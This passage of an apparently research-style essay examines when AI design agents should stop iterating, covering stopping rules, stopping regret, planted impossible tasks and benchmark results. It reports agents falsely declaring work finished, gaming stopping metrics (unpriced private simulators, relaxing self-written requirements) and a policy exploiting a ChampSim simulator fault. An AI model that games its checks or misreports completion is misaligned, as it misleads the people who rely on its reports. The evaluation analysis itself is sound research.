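Suppose that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each test costs 0.02. If the best reward so far is *z*, another test improves on it by (1 − *z*)²/2 on average, which equals the cost of the test when *z* = 0.8. Each test has a 20% chance of reaching 0.8, so a search that stops there takes five tests on average. Its average reward is 0.9 and its average cost is 0.1, leaving a net value of 0.8.

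Someone who had to fix the number of tests in advance would do best with six, for a net value of 6/7 − 0.12 ≈ 0.74. Being able to stop based on the results is therefore worth about 0.06, the price of three tests. Pandora's *z* is like one of Simon's aspiration levels, except that she calculates it from the price and the odds instead of learning it from experience.

When the boxes differ, each has its own reservation price. Pandora opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops when her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Weitzman gives the example of a research department with two possible technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is much better on average, yet the best plan is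 to develop omega first, because a success would end the search.

A plateau is therefore not enough reason for an agent to stop. A bold idea that will probably fail may still be worth testing even when small changes to the current design no longer are.

Real design rounds break several of Weitzman's assumptions. An agent's next design is usually a revision of an earlier one, so the results are not independent, and each result changes what the agent should expect from untried designs. The agent does not know the distribution of scores in advance, and a fixed budget adds a deadline. Weitzman warns that the rule "does not readily generalize". The unknown distribution may be the least serious problem. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning processes, but Weitzman saw no simple rule for rewards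 that depend on each other.

### A rule that works for lists of numbers

The nearest working substitute comes from Bayesian optimisation, the method that used a statistical model to compete with agents on the gene data and the single crown. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) adapted Weitzman's reservation prices to the choice of tests. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, added a rule for when to stop. For each untested design *x*, the statistical model gives a range of likely scores, and from these the optimiser calculates EI(*x*), the expected improvement over the best score so far. The search stops when

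EI(*x*) ≤ *λ* · *c*(*x*) for every untested *x*,

where *c*(*x*) is the cost of the test and *λ* converts that cost into units of the score. If a gain of 0.01 in accuracy is worth 1,000 seconds of computing, *λ* is 0.00001 per second.

The model changes after every test, so the rule can handle results that depend on each other. Xie and colleagues prove that, when paired with a suitable method for choosing tests, the rule does at least as well on average as stopping after the first test. This guarantee is modest, but many of the other combinations of stopping rule and selection method they tried failed to meet it in practice.

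They also used the rule to tune machine-learning models on 35 datasets. It ranked in the top three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 of the datasets, depending on the price and on how the optimiser chose its tests. In a separate benchmark with three image datasets, simpler rules did better on two. One such rule stops when the best score has not changed for five tests.

The rule has two limits that matter for design agents. The statistical model is unreliable at first, so Xie and colleagues allowed no stopping in the first 20 tests of their main experiments, which is more than the 15 simulations in the whole stent run. The rule also needs a defined set of possible designs so the optimiser can calculate an expected improvement for each one. An agent that writes its design as code and can change the design's whole form has no such set. It must estimate the value of another round some other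 way, and researchers must judge from the outside how good that estimate is.

### The value lost by a bad stop

*Stopping regret* is the net value that an agent lost by stopping when it did, compared with the best stopping point on the same run. If best(*t*) is the best feasible score after *t* rounds, *c* is the cost of a round in units of the score, and the agent stopped after round *τ*, then

stopping regret = maxₜ [best(*t*) − *c*·*t*] − [best(*τ*) − *c*·*τ*].

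The table shows this calculation for an invented run with a penalty of 1 point per round. The last column gives the penalties per round for which each stop would have been best.

| Stop after round | Best score so far | Net value | Stopping regret | Best stop if a round costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 24 or more |
| 1 | 24 | 23 | 4 | 3 to 24 |
| 2 | 27 | 25 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 29 | 26 | 1 | exactly 2 |
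| 4 | 31 | 27 | 0 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 5 | 31.5 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 6 | 31.6 | 25.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 or less |

The best time to stop is after round 4. An agent that stopped after round 2 would lose 2.0 points, and one that stopped after round 6 would lose 1.4, even though it would have the highest score.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, use nearly the same measure to score a different decision, how many tools to give an agent before it starts work. They prove that the regret is the sum of the mistakes, each weighted by how much was at stake. In the invented run, stopping after round 2 is one mistake, which adds 2.0 to the regret. An agent that stops after round 6 has made two mistakes, continuing after round 4 (0.5) and after round 5 (0.9).

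The resources counted for a round should include those used to decide whether to run it. *STARE* (2026), on agents that answer questions about long videos, adds the resources used by any further assessments to the total for each later stopping point. If a simulation needs few resources, a design agent that deliberates for a long time about running it may use more on the deliberation than on the simulation.

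The scores should come from an independent check of the best design from each round. Otherwise an agent that exploits a flaw in the simulator in round 6 will seem to have been right to continue.

Stopping regret also relies on hindsight, so it can penalize an agent that was right to stop. Suppose that after round 4, another round has a one-in-ten chance of adding 5 points. The expected gain is 0.5 points, less than the 1 point deducted for each round, so the agent should stop. But if researchers run the extra round anyway, one time in ten they will find the 5 points and record a regret of 4. The agent's average regret will be 0.4.

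Some regret may be unavoidable even for a good stopping rule. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) proves this for systems that decide how long to plan from internal cost estimates. Two tasks can produce identical estimates even when further planning helps in only one of them, so any fixed rule based only on those estimates must incur some regret on one of the two. Requiring zero regret on every task is therefore unreasonable, and comparing the agent with other stopping rules on the same runs is fairer.

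### Observing the rounds that never happened

An evaluator can detect a late stop from the record of the run, because the better stopping point came earlier, but can't detect a premature stop this way. If the agent in the invented run stops after round 2, rounds 3 to 6 never happen, and its decision looks perfect when judged on the first two rounds.

Researchers can find out what further rounds would have achieved by forcing the run to continue. When the agent submits its design, the harness records the submission, saves the conversation and files, and starts several copies from that point without the option to stop. Each copy runs for a number of rounds that the researchers fixed beforehand. Averaging over several copies reduces the problem of hindsight. Suppose one more round adds 0, 0, 0 and 3 points in four copies, for an average gain of 0.75. If the score deducts 1 point per round, that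 average supports the agent's decision to stop, although judging by the fourth copy alone, stopping would seem to have lost 2 points.

Telling the restarted copies to continue would hint that the design is not good enough, so it is better to delete the submission from their record and let them choose another test. A copy might still make only token changes if its earlier reasoning had concluded that the work was finished. Researchers can also give a fresh agent the files without the conversation. If the fresh agent quickly finds a large improvement, the first one stopped too soon by any practical standard, even if it would not have found the improvement itself.

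*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of scoring every possible stopping point to medical diagnosis. A model reads a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient and decides after each answer whether there is enough information to stop. A separate model makes a diagnosis from the conversation so far. The researchers knew how often that diagnosis would be right at each point, so they could see where the first model should have stopped.

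They also compared each model with a baseline that ends every conversation at that model's own average stopping point. If the baseline does just as well, the model is not adapting its stopping point to each conversation. The same comparison would work for design. An agent that stops after nine rounds on average should get better results than a harness that ends every run after nine rounds.

Researchers can also change the price of a test, as in the proposed battery benchmark. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, cutting the price from 0.02 to 0.005 raises Pandora's reservation price from 0.8 to 0.9 and doubles the average number of tests from five to ten. Real design tasks don't allow such exact predictions, but a higher price should still make the best stopping point earlier. In the invented run, raising the cost of a round from 1 to 2.5 moves it from round 4 to round 2. Researchers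 have to run the agent again at the new price, because the agent could not respond to a price it had not seen.

### Planted finished and impossible tasks

Forced continuation can only estimate when an agent should have stopped. Researchers can also plant tasks for which they know the answer in advance.

A finished task starts with a design that already meets the specification and cannot be improved enough to matter. The metal bar from the stent researchers' separate experiment would be suitable, because its best shape is uniform. An agent given a uniform bar should check it and stop.

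An impossible task has limits that no design can satisfy together. For example, a task might require a battery to charge from 10% to 80% within 15 minutes, but never allow the current to exceed the level that would fill an empty cell in 30 minutes. Even at the highest allowed current, the charge takes 0.7 × 30 = 21 minutes, so the agent can prove that the task is impossible without running any tests.

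Every planted task where stopping is right needs a counterpart where stopping is wrong, such as a bar that is still too thick at one end or a battery task with a known solution. Otherwise, an agent that always stops would get a perfect score. If stopping is right on half of the tasks, an agent that always stops and one that always continues both score 50%. Researchers should report the two kinds of error separately, because giving up on a solvable task may matter much more to a customer than running a few unnecessary tests.

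Jason Liu (2026) used this approach in *When May an Agent Stop?* to test ways of deciding whether an agent that looks up and combines data has finished. Each of 48 artificial tasks has one sound version, in which the evidence supports the whole answer, and eight faulty versions. In some of the faulty versions, a required item is missing, the evidence concerns the wrong subject, or an error is hidden inside a call that appeared to succeed. Liu also counts continuing on the sound version as an error, because otherwise a rule that always continues would get a perfect score. Some tasks lack the necessary data, so the correct response is to abstain.

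The same faults would be easy to plant in the bracket project. The record could include a stress test of the previous version or a simulation that crashed and returned a stress of zero, or it could omit any test of how far the bracket bends. An agent that reads only the summary line "all tests passed" would stop too soon.

To guard against this mistake, Liu also proposes that the agent may declare a task complete only if it submits a certificate linking every required claim to a valid record. A program can check the links and recompute the values. For the bracket, the claims about load, bending and weight would all have to refer to tests of the final version. A certificate cannot show that the simulator was accurate or that the specification included everything the workshop needed.

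### Who sets the price of a test?

Stopping regret depends on the conversion rate *c*, so someone has to choose it. Xie and colleagues treat *c* as a constant set by whoever poses the problem. An agent working unsupervised can still satisfy claim 2 if people give it *c* as part of the specification. But an agent that chooses its own *c* after seeing the results can justify any stop. In the invented run, every round is the best place to stop for some value of *c*.

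People may not know how many simulations an improvement is worth either. Simon described two officials who ran Milwaukee's playgrounds in the 1930s and kept disagreeing about how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. His economics books suggested that they should balance the returns from the two activities, but nobody could measure those returns. An engineer may similarly be unable to say how many simulations a 1% reduction in strain is worth.

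If people can at least name a budget, Xie and colleagues show how to derive a price from it. Let *B* be the budget, *C* the cost of the first test, and *U* the expected gap between the first design and the best possible one. The conversion rate is then

*λ* = *U*/(*B* − *C*).

With an expected gap of 30 points, a budget of 16 and tests that cost 1 each, another test must be expected to add at least 2 points. This rule keeps expected spending within the budget, but Xie and colleagues warn that it may leave much of the money unspent. With 2 points deducted per round, the invented run's net value is the same after rounds 2, 3 and 4 and lower after that, so there would be no reason to use most of the 16 tests.

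If nobody can say how many points a round must add to be worth running, researchers can infer the agent's own threshold from when it stops. An agent that stopped after round 2 of the invented run acted as if the threshold was between 2 and 3 points. If its stops on many tasks imply roughly the same threshold, the agent is at least consistent, and the customer can judge whether that threshold is sensible.

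### How an agent could game the scores

Even without trying to game these measures, an agent can score well on them without good judgement. Developers who train agents on a score will reinforce any behaviour that raises it.

Stopping regret is easy to game because it is measured against the agent's own later rounds. If the copies made to continue do nothing useful, the original stop gets zero regret. An agent that never improves on its starting design also gets zero regret if it stops immediately. Having a different agent continue some of the runs helps with the first problem, and reporting the final design's net value alongside the regret helps with the second.

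An agent can also shift its work to anything that isn't priced. If only official simulations cost money, it could write its own crude simulator, run it for hours and appear very economical.

The comparison with a fixed budget tests whether an agent adapts, but not whether it stops at the right time overall. An agent that always runs twice as long as it should is compared with a baseline that also runs twice as long, so the comparison doesn't reveal the excess. When researchers change the price instead, an agent could learn to run fewer tests whenever the price is higher, without considering its results. Researchers can check for this by keeping the price fixed and comparing tasks where the gains continue with tasks where they soon level off.

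A pass mark gives an agent a reason to lower its standards. Simon's decision makers lower theirs when good options are scarce, which may be reasonable for a person who is free to choose. An agent that writes its own requirements could relax them after every failed test until its design passes. In Liu's method, the agent cannot write the list of requirements during the run.

Planted impossible tasks stop being a useful test once an agent can recognise them. If simple arithmetic exposes a contradiction in every one, an agent can pass by checking for such contradictions, yet still use its whole budget on a bracket that only a stress analysis would rule out. The proportion of planted tasks also matters, because an agent trained on a benchmark where a third of the tasks are impossible may learn to give up too readily on real projects, where far fewer are.

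## Do current agents stop at the right time?

Current agents stop too late on some tasks and too early on others. When they repair software, they usually keep working long after the repair is correct. On open-ended tasks, they often stop when they could still improve the result, and some seem to decide when to stop based on the limit they were given. The evidence for design is mostly indirect, because few of the studies below continued a run past the agent's stopping point to measure how much another round would improve the result.

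### Repairs that were already correct

Researchers can measure most exactly whether an agent stops at the right time when it is fixing a bug, because hidden tests can identify the first version that worked. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) ran agents with five different models on real software issues from three SWE-bench collections. They saved the code after every step of each run, then ran every distinct version through the benchmark's official tests, which the agents never saw.

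In the main experiments, which used two open models, 35% to 60% of the steps in a typical successful run came after the first correct fix. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and then took ten more steps. Agents spent roughly half or more of the extra steps on tests and builds, and much of the rest on reading code. In 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version.

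These stops are late only in hindsight, because an agent that cannot see the official tests has to check its own work, and its first edit is often wrong. If Laguna-XS.2 had always submitted its first edit on tasks in nine programming languages, it would have lost the correct fix in 52% of the runs that ever reached one. Qwen3-Coder would have lost 18% of its correct fixes on the Python tasks the same way. Some checking is clearly worthwhile, but nobody can say how much is too much without setting a penalty for each step.

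Cim and colleagues also measured only late stopping. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the Python tasks, and in some of its failures it may have stopped too early, treating the bug as fixed when it was not.

MAST, a 2025 catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). One type is stopping before the task is complete, and another is failing to recognise that it is complete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the catalogue to its own agents and attributed 6.2% of their failures to stopping early and 12.4% to not recognising completion. MAST's own percentages have changed between revisions, so *Maat* (2026) omits the figures for individual types.

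### Agents that finish too soon

*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) describes a task closer to design work, in which a language model restructures a program's loops to make it run faster, measures the result and tries again. The model can declare that no promising change is left, and it often did so too soon. Sometimes it stopped after a large speed-up, apparently to avoid losing the gain. At other times it gave up after several failed attempts.

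Stopping after a large gain can be sensible. Weitzman's rule is to stop once the best result exceeds the reservation price of every untried option, and a large gain may lift it that far. But if the harness keeps the best version, fear of spoiling a good result is no reason to stop. Several failures leave the best result unchanged, so stopping after them is right only if they have made the remaining ideas look worse. The developers responded to these habits by having the harness prompt the model to continue and by restarting the whole process several times.

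Some early stops look like an agent waiting for a user's reply, as a chatbot would. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen 3.7 Max was supposed to carry out a research project. It wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction and ended the run after about 65 seconds, without writing any experiment. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents stop this way.

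Anthropic's engineers have described other causes. In one of their early harnesses, a series of agents built an application, each continuing from the files the previous one had left. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* reports that once some features worked, a new agent would declare the whole project finished. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, the remedy was to have the first agent write a comprehensive list of required features.

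A later Anthropic post on harness design reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to wrap up its work when it estimated that it was near the limit of its context, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The engineers responded by clearing the context and giving notes to a fresh agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Opus 4.5 no longer behaved this way and that the resets had become "dead weight". A stopping habit measured on one model may therefore disappear in the next. Several studies in this section used small or older models, so their figures are better evidence about methods than about the strongest agents of late 2026.

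### Design tasks without a pass mark

The best recent evidence on design comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks cover subjects such as electric aircraft, concrete buildings and GPU kernels, and no score marks a task as finished. Agents can test their work on some cases, but the final score comes from hidden cases. Fourteen models each attempted every task eight times, and 91% of the attempts ended when the agent made its own final submission. The decision to stop is therefore largely the agent's, unlike in *Frontier-Eng*, which fixes the number of rounds at 100.

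| Model | Share of the time limit used | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 41.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 29.1% |

A score of 100% means reaching an estimate of what is attainable. Agents get no credit for unused time, so an agent should stop early only if it expects further work to be useless or harmful. Cole and colleagues ran six of the models at a range of time limits, and all six scored higher with more time. On five of the tasks, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher at the full time limit than at half of it, and both still finished 50 points short of the maximum.

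This suggests, but does not prove, that the models with time to spare were stopping too soon. The comparison uses separate runs with different time limits, and a run that stopped might have had nothing useful left to try. On two of the five tasks, one more hour in a new run added only half a point. The benchmark's designers also rejected tasks on which a frontier agent already did well, so nearly every remaining task had a lot of room for improvement. On ordinary projects, agents may waste more time and miss fewer improvements.

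The Claude models stopped after using about the same share of their time, whatever the limit. For example, an agent that uses three quarters of its time works for six hours when it has eight and for three hours when it has four. If it were judging whether another hour of work was worthwhile, the limit should matter much less. The models may have planned bigger projects when they had more time, as an engineer does with a week instead of a day. The longer runs did score higher, which fits that explanation. But it still means that whoever sets the limit has a large part in deciding when the agent stops.

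*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents built on much smaller models, which looked up answers in a source that kept failing. The agents rarely stopped when they judged its results useless. When told they had eight actions, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the eighth. With sixteen actions, they shifted to answering on the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls to the failing source, without answering more questions correctly. Telling agents that they were allowed to stop made them stop indiscriminately.

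A source that never works is the closest of these cases to an impossible design task. Luo, Wen and Wang's *Agentic Abstention* (2026), as Jason Liu summarises it, treats such situations as a repeated choice between answering, gathering more information and declining to answer. OWE-Bench cannot test whether a design agent would recognise an impossible task, because all its tasks leave room for improvement.

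OWE-Bench shows that agents misjudge how good their finished designs are. Models scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the visible ones they could test, and they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. An agent that stops when its visible score reaches a target will therefore often stop before its design meets that target in use. Visible scores still help an agent choose among its attempts. Choosing the best of eight by visible score would keep about half of the gain available from choosing by hidden score.

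### Training a model to stop

CaRT, which Liu and colleagues tested on medical conversations, tries to teach a model to decide whether to stop based on what it has learned so far. It starts with conversations in which one question and answer sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis. The correct decision right after that exchange is to stop. The researchers then replace the exchange with a less useful one, so that the chance of a correct diagnosis falls below 30%, and label the altered conversation "continue". The two conversations are nearly the same length and differ only in the decisive information. GPT-4o writes a reason for each decision, and the researchers train a small model on the pairs.

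The matched pairs matter because a model trained on examples of good and bad stopping points without them became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, both this model and the untrained one did worse than a rule that always asked the same number of questions. CaRT did better than such a rule on skin conditions, though by a smaller margin than on familiar cases.

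In a separate test, models had to tell original conversations from altered ones, 102 in all. The untrained model was right 57% of the time, little better than guessing. Training on the pairs without written reasons raised this to 85%, while the full method, which includes the reasons, reached only 66%. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasons still gave the model more general internal representations, because a simple classifier using those representations scored 77% on unseen conversations, compared with 65% when the model was trained without reasons. That test included only about 30 conversations, so the difference could easily be chance.

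CaRT also improved accuracy on competition mathematics while using fewer tokens, so it can work outside medicine. Applying it to design would take a lot of computation. In the medical conversations, a small model's diagnosis was enough to label each point, but for a stent each label would require several more two-hour simulations. Software and small circuits are more realistic places to try it because their tests are fast. The training would also need a penalty for each round, because a design is rarely right or wrong in the way a diagnosis is.

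### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

Monitoring a model's output to decide when to stop takes less compute than changing the model. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) used one agent to write an answer and another to criticise it, for up to six rounds. A small program turned each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The loop ended early if the meaning barely changed for two rounds in a row.

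On 60 test questions that required combining facts from several passages, this rule stopped after 3.9 rounds on average. It used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, and the quality score was almost the same (0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1). A version that also had a language model judge every draft used more than twice as many tokens as the full six rounds and did not improve quality. A third rule stopped when the critic approved the answer, but it saved nothing because the critic almost never approved one before the limit.

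The savings are less impressive than they sound, because the first draft scored 0.030 higher on average than the sixth and needed 86% fewer tokens. Shrivastava acknowledges that short factual questions leave little to improve through iteration. Both agents and the judge also used an old model with 8 billion parameters.

Choosing the best round for each question after seeing all the scores would have raised quality by 0.115. Shrivastava concludes that finding the best round is the harder problem. Some of that gain is probably not real, since luck tends to inflate the highest of six noisy scores. But Anthropic's engineer also regularly preferred a middle version to the last when an agent revised websites 5 to 15 times. Harnesses that keep the highest-scoring version avoid this loss only if their scores are reliable.

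For design, a rule that stops a run when the work barely changes between rounds would prevent some late stops. In the last two rounds of the stent run, the agent moved the crown edges by too little to matter, and such a rule might have avoided those simulations. It would also end runs that are stuck on small edits but need a bold change. In one of Anthropic's runs, an agent spent nine rounds on a polished but conventional page for a museum, then discarded it and built a gallery that visitors could walk through. The rule could easily have ended that run before the tenth round.

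### Checking a claim to be finished

Jason Liu's certificates address a different failure, in which an agent says it has finished when it has not. A certificate ties every required answer to a valid record. Liu compared the certificate check with other ways of accepting an agent's claim that it has finished. The first experiment used 288 frozen situations with one planted fault each and 36 sound ones. In the second, agents ran live, starting 66 times from incomplete work and 66 times from sound work.

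| Who accepts the claim | Faulty claims accepted (of 288) | Sound claims blocked (of 36) | Unsupported endings from incomplete work (of 66) | Runs finished with support (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own signal | 252 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| The agent, after checking itself | 252 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| An existing critic | 252 | 0 | 47 | 84 |
| The same critic with a recovery step | Not tested | Not tested | 40 | 92 |
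| A critic that reads the full record | 56 | 18 | 18 | 64 |
| The certificate check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Asking the agent to check itself made no difference. A language model that read the full record caught most of the faults, but it also blocked half of the sound claims, so it partly replaced premature stops with late ones. The certificate check made neither mistake.

Compared with the critic that had a recovery step, the certificate check reduced unsupported endings from 40 to 0, but it raised the number of runs that finished properly only from 92 to 97. Most of the runs that would have ended with a false claim instead ended with no claim. This is useful because a customer can act on a failure that isn't presented as a success, but the agent had not become much better at completing the task. The check also required about one extra decision per run.

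The perfect scores reflect how closely the test matched the check. The tasks were artificial data queries with exact answers, and every agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Liu acknowledges that he deliberately chose the planted faults to match the conditions the certificate verifies. When he removed the condition that every required answer must be present, all 36 incomplete answers passed the check. The check relies on a list, written in advance, of every answer the task requires, where its evidence may come from and which calculations are allowed, and open design work seldom comes with such a list.

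An engineer at Anthropic built a checker for work that has no exact answers. One agent wrote an application, and another clicked through and graded it. Before each stage, the two agreed on what would count as done. Without help, the first agent built a game-making program whose games did not respond to the player. With the checker and a planning agent, it built one whose games worked, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. Because the example compares only one run of each kind, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the checker, the planner or the larger budget.

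The checker was too lenient at first. It found real faults, but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, compared its verdicts with his own and rewrote its instructions. He repeated this several times before he found its grading reasonable. He considered this easier than making the builder critical of its own work, but it meant that the agents' standard for finished work included much of his own judgment.

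A checker can also reopen a run after the agent has stopped. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.5 improve a model that predicts wildfires. With prompts alone, the agent tended to accept the first plausible mechanism and write its report. They added a program that monitored the run, sent the evidence to a second copy of GPT-5.5, and returned the agent to work if the result did not meet the task's written rules.

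In one run this forced another round of search, which kept the original model, so the extra work increased confidence in the design without improving it. In another, the judge rejected the candidate with the highest overall score (0.6774) in favour of one that scored 0.6767, because the higher-scoring candidate made predictions for northern forests much worse. A search that relied on the score alone would have ended on the wrong design. This second run is Srinivasan and Paragiri's clearest evidence, and they do not know how often the loop would change an outcome.

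### A loop without a stopping decision

Developers can also decide in advance when the agent should stop, rather than leaving it to the agent. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves and repeats. Karpathy instructs the agent not to stop, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a loop that continues indefinitely. Fortune (2026) mentions a stopping criterion in the instructions, but this may refer to the fixed length of each experiment.

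Verdent, a software vendor, cites press reports that one two-day run tried 700 changes and found 20 improvements that could be combined. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The other 680 experiments, about 97%, added nothing. That is acceptable when each experiment takes five minutes on a single graphics processor and the harness discards failures. If each had been a $100 test on a real battery, those 680 would have cost $68,000.

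Taking the decision to stop away from the agent is good engineering when an extra round of tests uses almost no resources, because the agent can no longer give up early. But it also removes the evidence of whether the agent can stop at the right time. A run that only a person or a budget can end, even one with a good result, is evidence of at most claim 1 and the agent's decisions about how to search.

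### Who decides what "finished" means?

A separate checker solves the problem only for requirements that someone writes down. A certificate for the pump bracket would have covered the load and the maximum bend, but the checker would still have approved inner corners that the workshop could not cut, because the engineer had not listed cuttable corners as a requirement.

A checker works less well for the other reasons to stop. A failed check does not show that a task is impossible, and Liu's program has a separate rule for deciding when to give up. A list of requirements also cannot determine whether a lighter bracket is worth another day of simulation. Even if people decide beforehand how much improvement would justify another round, the agent or a statistical model still has to estimate how much that round would improve the design. OWE-Bench suggests that agents are too optimistic even about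 work they have already done.

For most design tasks, then, a checker moves the problem to whoever writes the requirements. This is still an improvement, because people can inspect requirements written before the run, reuse them, and correct them when a design fails in the workshop.

Agents can write the requirements too. Anthropic's planner turned one sentence into a specification with 16 features, and the builder and checker agreed on 27 criteria for a single stage. But when the engineer played the finished game, he got stuck behind a wall that his character could not jump over. Either no criterion covered this or the checker missed it.

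## Why are convincing demonstrations rare?

The stent, the small processors and the C compiler each lack something a convincing demonstration needs, such as repeated runs, a comparison with independent attempts or a check the agent could not see. Convincing demonstrations may be rare because agents seldom manage unsupervised design (the *ability explanation*), or because agents manage it fairly often but few people do the work of proving it (the *proof explanation*).

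Counting demonstrations cannot settle the matter. Suppose that people start *A* design projects with agents, that a share *p* of these succeed without help, and that someone documents a share *d* of the successes with proper controls. The expected number of convincing demonstrations is then

*N* = *A* · *p* · *d*.

Five convincing demonstrations out of 1,000 projects could mean that agents succeed half the time but only one success in a hundred gets proper controls. It could also mean that agents succeed once in a hundred tries and half of those successes get proper controls. To tell which is true, someone has to measure the success rate in projects where nearly every run, including the failures, got proper controls.

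### What ten runs would cost

An agent can propose a part in minutes, but finding out whether the part works may take a detailed simulation, a manufactured sample or years of use. Most claims are therefore tested only in a simulator. Whether cost justifies stopping there depends on what is being designed, so it helps to price the same experiment for two examples. The experiment consists of ten agent runs, ten runs of best-of-*n* on the same budget, three designs by people, and an independent check of all 23 final designs.

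In the first case, a test takes two hours, as it did for the stent. Starostina and colleagues spent about $19 on model calls and simulated 14 new designs in their clean run. The more detailed model took 17 to 39 hours per design. The estimate assumes that a processor with a simulation licence costs $10 an hour and that each engineer works 40 hours a week at $100 an hour.

In the second case, the check is a manufactured chip. *Chipstitch* (Kim, Yarzada and colleagues, 2025) lists the lowest prices for a place on a shared run, where several customers split the cost of a wafer. They range from $6,250 for an old 180-nanometre process to $80,000 for Intel's 16-nanometre process. Kim and colleagues also say that a chip takes a full team six months to a few years. The estimate assumes that each human design takes five engineers six months and allows $1,000 of model calls per agent run. That is far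 more than Hsu's processors needed and far less than Carlini's compiler did.

| | Two-hour test | Manufactured chip |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls, 20 runs | $400 | $20,000 |
| Tests during the design work | $6,400 (644 hours) | Little, with free tools |
| Three human designs | $12,000 | $1.5 million |
| Independent check of 23 designs | Up to $9,000 | $144,000 at 180 nm; $1.84 million at 16 nm |
| **Total** | **About $28,000** | **$1.7 million to $3.4 million** |

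These totals leave out building the simulation, packaging the chips and making test boards. The hourly rates are guesses, but many research groups could afford the stent experiment even if those rates doubled, so money does not explain why nobody has repeated the stent run ten times. Starostina and colleagues give a more practical reason, which is that they shared their simulation licences with coworkers. The designs therefore mostly ran one after another, and a single run took 35 hours. Ten runs in a row would take about two weeks, not counting any controls.

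For chips, cost is a real barrier to a university group, mainly because of the human baseline. Manufacturing alone can be cheap. Halfacree's *wafer.space Delivers 1,000 Chips of Your Own Design* describes a service that makes 1,000 copies of a customer's chip from $7 each. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) reports that students now submit designs for manufacturing, and that one student chip submitted in summer 2025 was made and passed its electrical tests. With a published human design as the baseline, the cheapest version of the experiment would cost about $145,000, but the agent might remember that design.

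Newer processes cost much more. The smallest standard order on GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process costs €71,280 on Europractice's 2026 price list. A finished product is far more expensive. *Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities in Europe* (2025) puts the cost of a production-ready design at from $5 million for 130 nanometres to $725 million for 2 nanometres. A company needs only the test chip to prove that its agent can design a working chip, but a company that claims to beat Nvidia, as Architect Labs does, needs something closer to the product.

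Manufacturing also takes time. Tower Semiconductor's *2026 MPW schedule* (2026) shows five to ten months between the deadline for a layout and the shipping date. Even if Architect Labs had sent Redwood to a factory when it announced the design in August 2026, the chips would not have arrived before 2027, so their absence so far is not evidence that the design is bad. If agent-designed chips arrive in 2027 and work, that will favour the proof explanation, but if they are broken or the companies stop mentioning them, that will favour the ability explanation.

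A manufactured chip may also add less information than people assume. Kim and colleagues call it a "receipt of credibility" and write that many funding agencies insist on one even though its results do not differ significantly from those of detailed simulations. They were proposing a cheaper way to make test chips, so they had no reason to play down what those chips reveal. But most of the designs tested this way came from people, who don't usually look for mistakes in a simulator.

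### What people had to prepare for ArchAgent

ArchAgent, a system from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, did find such a mistake (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, *ArchAgent*, 2026). The system designs cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory inside a processor, and the policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. ArchAgent has language models write policies as code, runs them in a widely used simulator called ChampSim, and builds on the better ones.

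One early policy exploited a fault in ChampSim that made it appear to beat the best published policy by 3% to 4%. Some data that should have gone to main memory was lost, which saved the simulated processor a lot of work. ChampSim had a check against this, but compiling the program for speed removed the check.

A full simulation with one processor core can take over 12 hours, and some with four cores take two to four days. For the single-core search, the researchers therefore used shortened simulations that finished within an hour, but some results did not hold up in longer ones. A more accurate test would have allowed fewer rounds of design, so in this case the time needed for accurate testing limited both what the system could achieve and what anyone could prove.

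Gupta, Jain and colleagues report that ArchAgent produced its best-known policy in two days "without human intervention". On a set of Google's workloads, the policy made the processor 5.3 percentage points faster than the best earlier policy did, measured against a simple standard policy. The claim may well be true of those two days. Before them, people had

- written the prompts, with expert advice and descriptions of earlier policies;
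- supplied the code of a leading policy as a starting point;
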